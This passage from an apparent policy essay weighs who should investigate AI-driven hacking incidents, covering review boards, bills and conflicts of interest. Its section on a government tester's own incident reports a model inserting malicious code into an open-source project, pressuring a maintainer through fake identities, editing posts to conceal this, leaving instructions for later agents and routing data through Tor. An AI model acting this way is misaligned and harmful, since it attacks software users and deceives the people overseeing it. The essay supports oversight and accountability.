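The report also shows how an outside investigation can lead a company to correct its own account. In September 2023 Microsoft published a theory that the hackers stole a digital key from a file left by a software crash. Microsoft later realized that it had no evidence the file contained the key, but did not correct the account until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

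Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, recused herself from this review because Google sells competing email services. Her replacement, Dmitri Alperovitch, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but left it in 2020. Recusals work when one company is under investigation, but they are harder to use when many are. Johnson lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the developers whose models carried out hacks in the second half of 2026. A board with a member from each might have lost its AI experts whenever it compared incidents across the industry.

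Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, perhaps because the US government is one of its most important customers. The board couldn't have forced it to, because Congress never granted the subpoena power that Homeland Security had requested for the board. The board also didn't fully control which cases it reviewed. Biden's order told it to begin with the Russian attack that spread through SolarWinds software, but it reviewed a flaw in a logging program called Log4j instead and never investigated the SolarWinds attack.

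In January 2025, in the first days of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board and of the department's other advisory committees. The board was investigating how Chinese hackers had entered US telephone companies. The department could dismiss its members easily because no law had established the board.

A law could give members fixed terms, but these don't guarantee independence either. In 2025 Trump removed Alvin Brown, a Senate-confirmed member of the NTSB, before Brown's term ended. The NTSB carried on because it had career staff, a budget from Congress and a legal duty to investigate. An AI board would need all three at least as much as it needed members protected from removal.

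### A government tester's own incident

Public bodies can have conflicts of interest when their own work causes an incident. In July 2026, models being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In 10 of those attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

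In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, then created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer rejected the code. When someone publicly challenged the agent, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

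On July 28, AISI noticed that one of its systems was sending data through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the tests within an hour. It told GitHub and published its account a week later. The institute had deliberately left internet access open and had the developers' cyber filters switched off. It said it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of this setup as models improved, had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and had sometimes worded the task so that it seemed impossible to complete legitimately.

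This is a candid list, and AISI published it much faster than OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in. But AISI also wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of the runs had gone as intended. That is true of the 122 runs taken together, although its figures imply that Mythos 5 broke the rules in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Combining those runs with runs by models that behaved better made the problem with Mythos 5 look smaller.

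AISI said in August that it intended to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two were still settling its scope. AISI was therefore negotiating the limits of an investigation into itself, as OpenAI had, and was doing so with a nonprofit it already worked with. By late November AISI had not listed a METR review among its publications. METR may still have been working on the review or planning to publish it separately, but AISI had not given a date for it, so there was no way to tell whether it was late.

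In the meantime, AISI acted on its own findings. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, then resumed most evaluations around October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026). Three weeks later it published a study of the model's conduct, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (UK AISI, 2026). AISI (2026) notes that Anthropic had done its own analysis. Having both is useful, but AISI had run the test and Anthropic had trained the model, so each had a reason to emphasize the other's part in the incident.

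AISI also depends on the companies it tests. It gets their advanced models under voluntary agreements, according to the Australian newspaper Country News. That puts AISI under the same pressure as METR. When a public tester's own work goes wrong, another country's institute could choose the investigator. AISI already has a partnership with its Australian counterpart, which was not involved in the July test.

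### Agencies that also use hacking for intelligence

The National Cyber Security Centre, which helped AISI improve its security, is part of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. In the US, much of the government's hacking expertise is at the NSA. These agencies could investigate an AI break-in very well, but they also break into foreign systems.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used previously unknown software flaws. An NSA investigator would learn about those flaws, and perhaps how a model had found them, before most of the software's users did. The agency could then get the flaws fixed or use them for spying, the same choice it has over flaws it discovers itself. It might also prefer a report with little detail about a capability it would like to copy.

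Governments are also customers of the developers, and an agency that relies on a cyber model may not want a finding that would force the developer to withdraw it. Intelligence staff could still advise on technical questions, as long as they don't lead the investigation or decide what to publish. The law should also require investigators to report every unrepaired flaw to the software's maker, so that an intelligence agency can't keep it secret.

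### Proposals since July 2026

In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the bill closest to creating an NTSB for AI. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to one party. The board would have its own engineers and forensic experts and could subpoena witnesses, but it would not assign legal fault.

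Markey's bill may define the board's cases too narrowly. The board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses. The Medicare portal belongs to Australia, and the German wiki is not critical infrastructure by any normal definition. Hugging Face is harder to classify because so many other companies use what it hosts. Markey intends the board to investigate incidents like these, so the bill should cover them explicitly. The board would also coordinate with the secretary of commerce, whose department has testing agreements with the developers and promotes American industry.

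Another bill, this one bipartisan, would create a cyber and AI review board. DiMolfetta (2026) reported it on November 18 in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, along with proposals for safeguards on federal AI agents and for closer coordination between the US cybersecurity agency and technology providers.

Other bills would regulate developers without taking the choice of investigator from them. Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November. The act would make companies publish and follow safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations, and set up channels for working with the government and outside researchers. Those channels could help an investigator, but they would give a public body much less power than appointing the investigator itself. According to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language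 to FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted in August to add rules on containing models to that act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a proposal to let Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. A shutdown order would protect people during an attack, but investigators would still need a preserved copy of the model afterwards.

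The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that Anthropic has been circulating its own bill, which would not require outside evaluators to have a license. This would let small specialists like METR take part without waiting for government approval, but it would also remove an obvious way to exclude evaluators who are incompetent or too close to a developer. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite language that would override some state laws.

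| Proposal | Power over investigations | Supporters and critics | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's investigation board | Can subpoena witnesses, review near misses; no assigning of fault | Markey and critics of company-run inquiries | Introduced in September |
| Cyber and AI review board | Creates a public board | Lawmakers from both parties | Proposed in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Channels for government and outside researchers; civil penalties | Two Democrats and a Republican | Outline |
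| FRONTIER Act amendment | Rules for containing models, not for choosing investigators | Subramanyam | Not law |
| "Kill switch" bill | Emergency shutdown orders | Ted Lieu and co-sponsors from both parties | Not law |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators need no license | Anthropic; safety advocates call it too weak | Draft under revision |
| METR's proposal | Outside investigators lead or review, by agreement | METR | Voluntary; partly followed |

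Sponsors of unfinished bills will have to reintroduce them when the new Congress meets in January. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites September reports that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus. It plans to bring developers, independent experts and officials together after security incidents, but cannot compel anyone to attend. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes the White House as steadfastly opposed to regulating AI. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a poll in which 91 percent of voters wanted safety guardrails.

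Congress can also investigate incidents itself. Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September and asked OpenAI for internal communications and technical records by October 1. He complained that the outside investigators had seen too little of what led to the attack and what followed. That is a fair criticism of their terms, which excluded OpenAI's safeguards and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that senators from both parties had sent the company separate demands for information. House Democrats promised on December 2 to begin their own investigations.

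Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, so they could get records that METR couldn't. But they have few people who can analyze a million-word transcript, their interest often ends with an election, and engineers will be less candid with members who want to assign blame. A congressional inquiry is better suited to finding out what executives knew and when.

Republicans and industry groups at the December hearing said the government should use existing laws. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, argued that people had designed the tests, issued the credentials and supervised the runs, and that the law can already hold them to a standard of reasonable care. He suggested that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigate deceptive practices. His argument has some force because the FTC can already compel companies to produce documents and answer questions. But it would mostly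 examine what a company had told its customers. It also brings enforcement cases, so company staff who spoke to it would be helping a potential opponent.

The European Commission already has stronger powers under the EU's AI Act. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. But it also fines companies, so it doesn't separate finding causes from assigning fault. Its mandate is to check compliance and assess serious risks within the EU.

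### How serious the objections are

Experts are scarce, but the shortage is manageable. If, to use invented numbers, 12 incidents a year needed a compulsory investigation and each took six people eight weeks, the total would be 576 person-weeks, or about 13 people working full-time. A few hundred people worked at specialist evaluation organizations in early 2026. The difficulty is that cases can coincide, as they did in late July and August, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI all had them at once. At six people each, five simultaneous investigations would have needed 30 people. A public body could keep people on retainer for such periods, as fire services do with part-time crews.

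A public investigator would still depend on the developer's models, both as evidence and as tools for reading the transcripts. A law could require the developer to supply these models without filters or speed limits. AISI has released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. Better tools of this kind would make it practical to read the transcripts with a less capable model from another source.

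Secrecy is a more serious problem, because a public body that investigated every developer would learn all their secrets. It could reduce this risk by inspecting the most sensitive records at the developers' offices and keeping few documents after a case ends. The remaining risk has to be weighed against what outsiders lose when each developer decides what its own investigators may see.

Political interference is harder to prevent. A president could appoint people friendly to one developer or hostile to another, and the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board shows how quickly an administration can end an inquiry. Legal triggers, career investigators and published deadlines would make interference easier to see but wouldn't rule it out. Letting the developer choose the investigator doesn't avoid politics either, since developers lobby the same officials.

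Delay may be the best argument for letting the developer start the investigation. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to report on Microsoft, while METR published its report on OpenAI within five weeks of the company's acknowledgment. Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, warned at the December hearing that a rule that takes two or three years to write may regulate technology that no longer exists. An investigator's report could likewise come out after the model has been retired. To limit delay, international aviation rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. An investigator of AI incidents could do the same, and warn other developers of an urgent danger the day it finds one.

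### Drawing investigators from an approved pool

A public body can use investigators it doesn't employ. British financial regulators can order a bank to undergo a review by a "skilled person", usually from a firm on an approved panel, and the bank pays. At first the bank had to hire the firm, but since 2013 the regulator has been able to hire it instead. Using outside firms gives the regulator access to far more specialists than it could afford to employ, although the firms also compete for other work from banks.

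The British system doesn't guarantee publication. After a review found that Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small-business customers badly, the regulator published only a summary in 2017. A parliamentary committee released the full report the following year. The founding rules of a pool for AI incidents should require publication.

| Arrangement | Who does the work | Main strength | Main weakness |
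|---|---|---|---|
| Public body reviews the developer's inquiry | The developer, then a small public team | Fast and cheap | Reviewers may see only what the developer collected |
| Public body approves a firm that the developer pays | A private firm | Many specialists available quickly | The firm may want the developer's next contract |
| Public body draws a team from a pool, with a levy paying for it | Specialists with delegated legal powers | The developer can't pick or pay its investigator | Few teams, which still need research access to models |
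| Permanent board with parties | Career staff, helped by the developer and victims | Keeps its experience from one case to the next | Slow to set up, and parties may steer it |

The pool is the most practical choice for serious incidents because it could begin with organizations that already exist. A small permanent staff would decide whether an incident met the trigger, order the developer to preserve its evidence, and draw the team from the pool. The team would use the public body's legal powers, and the developer and the victim would take part as parties. A central fund would pay for the work, as in the Gujarat trial. With the invented caseload above, 13 people at $500,000 a year each, plus $400,000 of model use per case, would cost about $11.3 million. A 0.1 percent levy on $11.3 billion of the developers' revenue would raise that amount.

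For less serious incidents, the developer could investigate and the public body could check a random sample of its reports. The public body should take over a case if it finds that the developer left out something important, or if the same failure appears at several companies. After AISI's incident, the institute tested OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that others rely on. A developer that could study only its own models would probably have missed that pattern.

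Developers could sign contracts with an independent trustee now, without waiting for Congress to set up a pool. They would agree to preserve evidence, accept whichever team the trustee draws, and let that team publish by a fixed date. The contracts couldn't bind a company that refused to sign, and a court would enforce them more slowly than a subpoena. But they would cover incidents that happen before a law passes, and they would give legislators some experience with the system before they made it compulsory.
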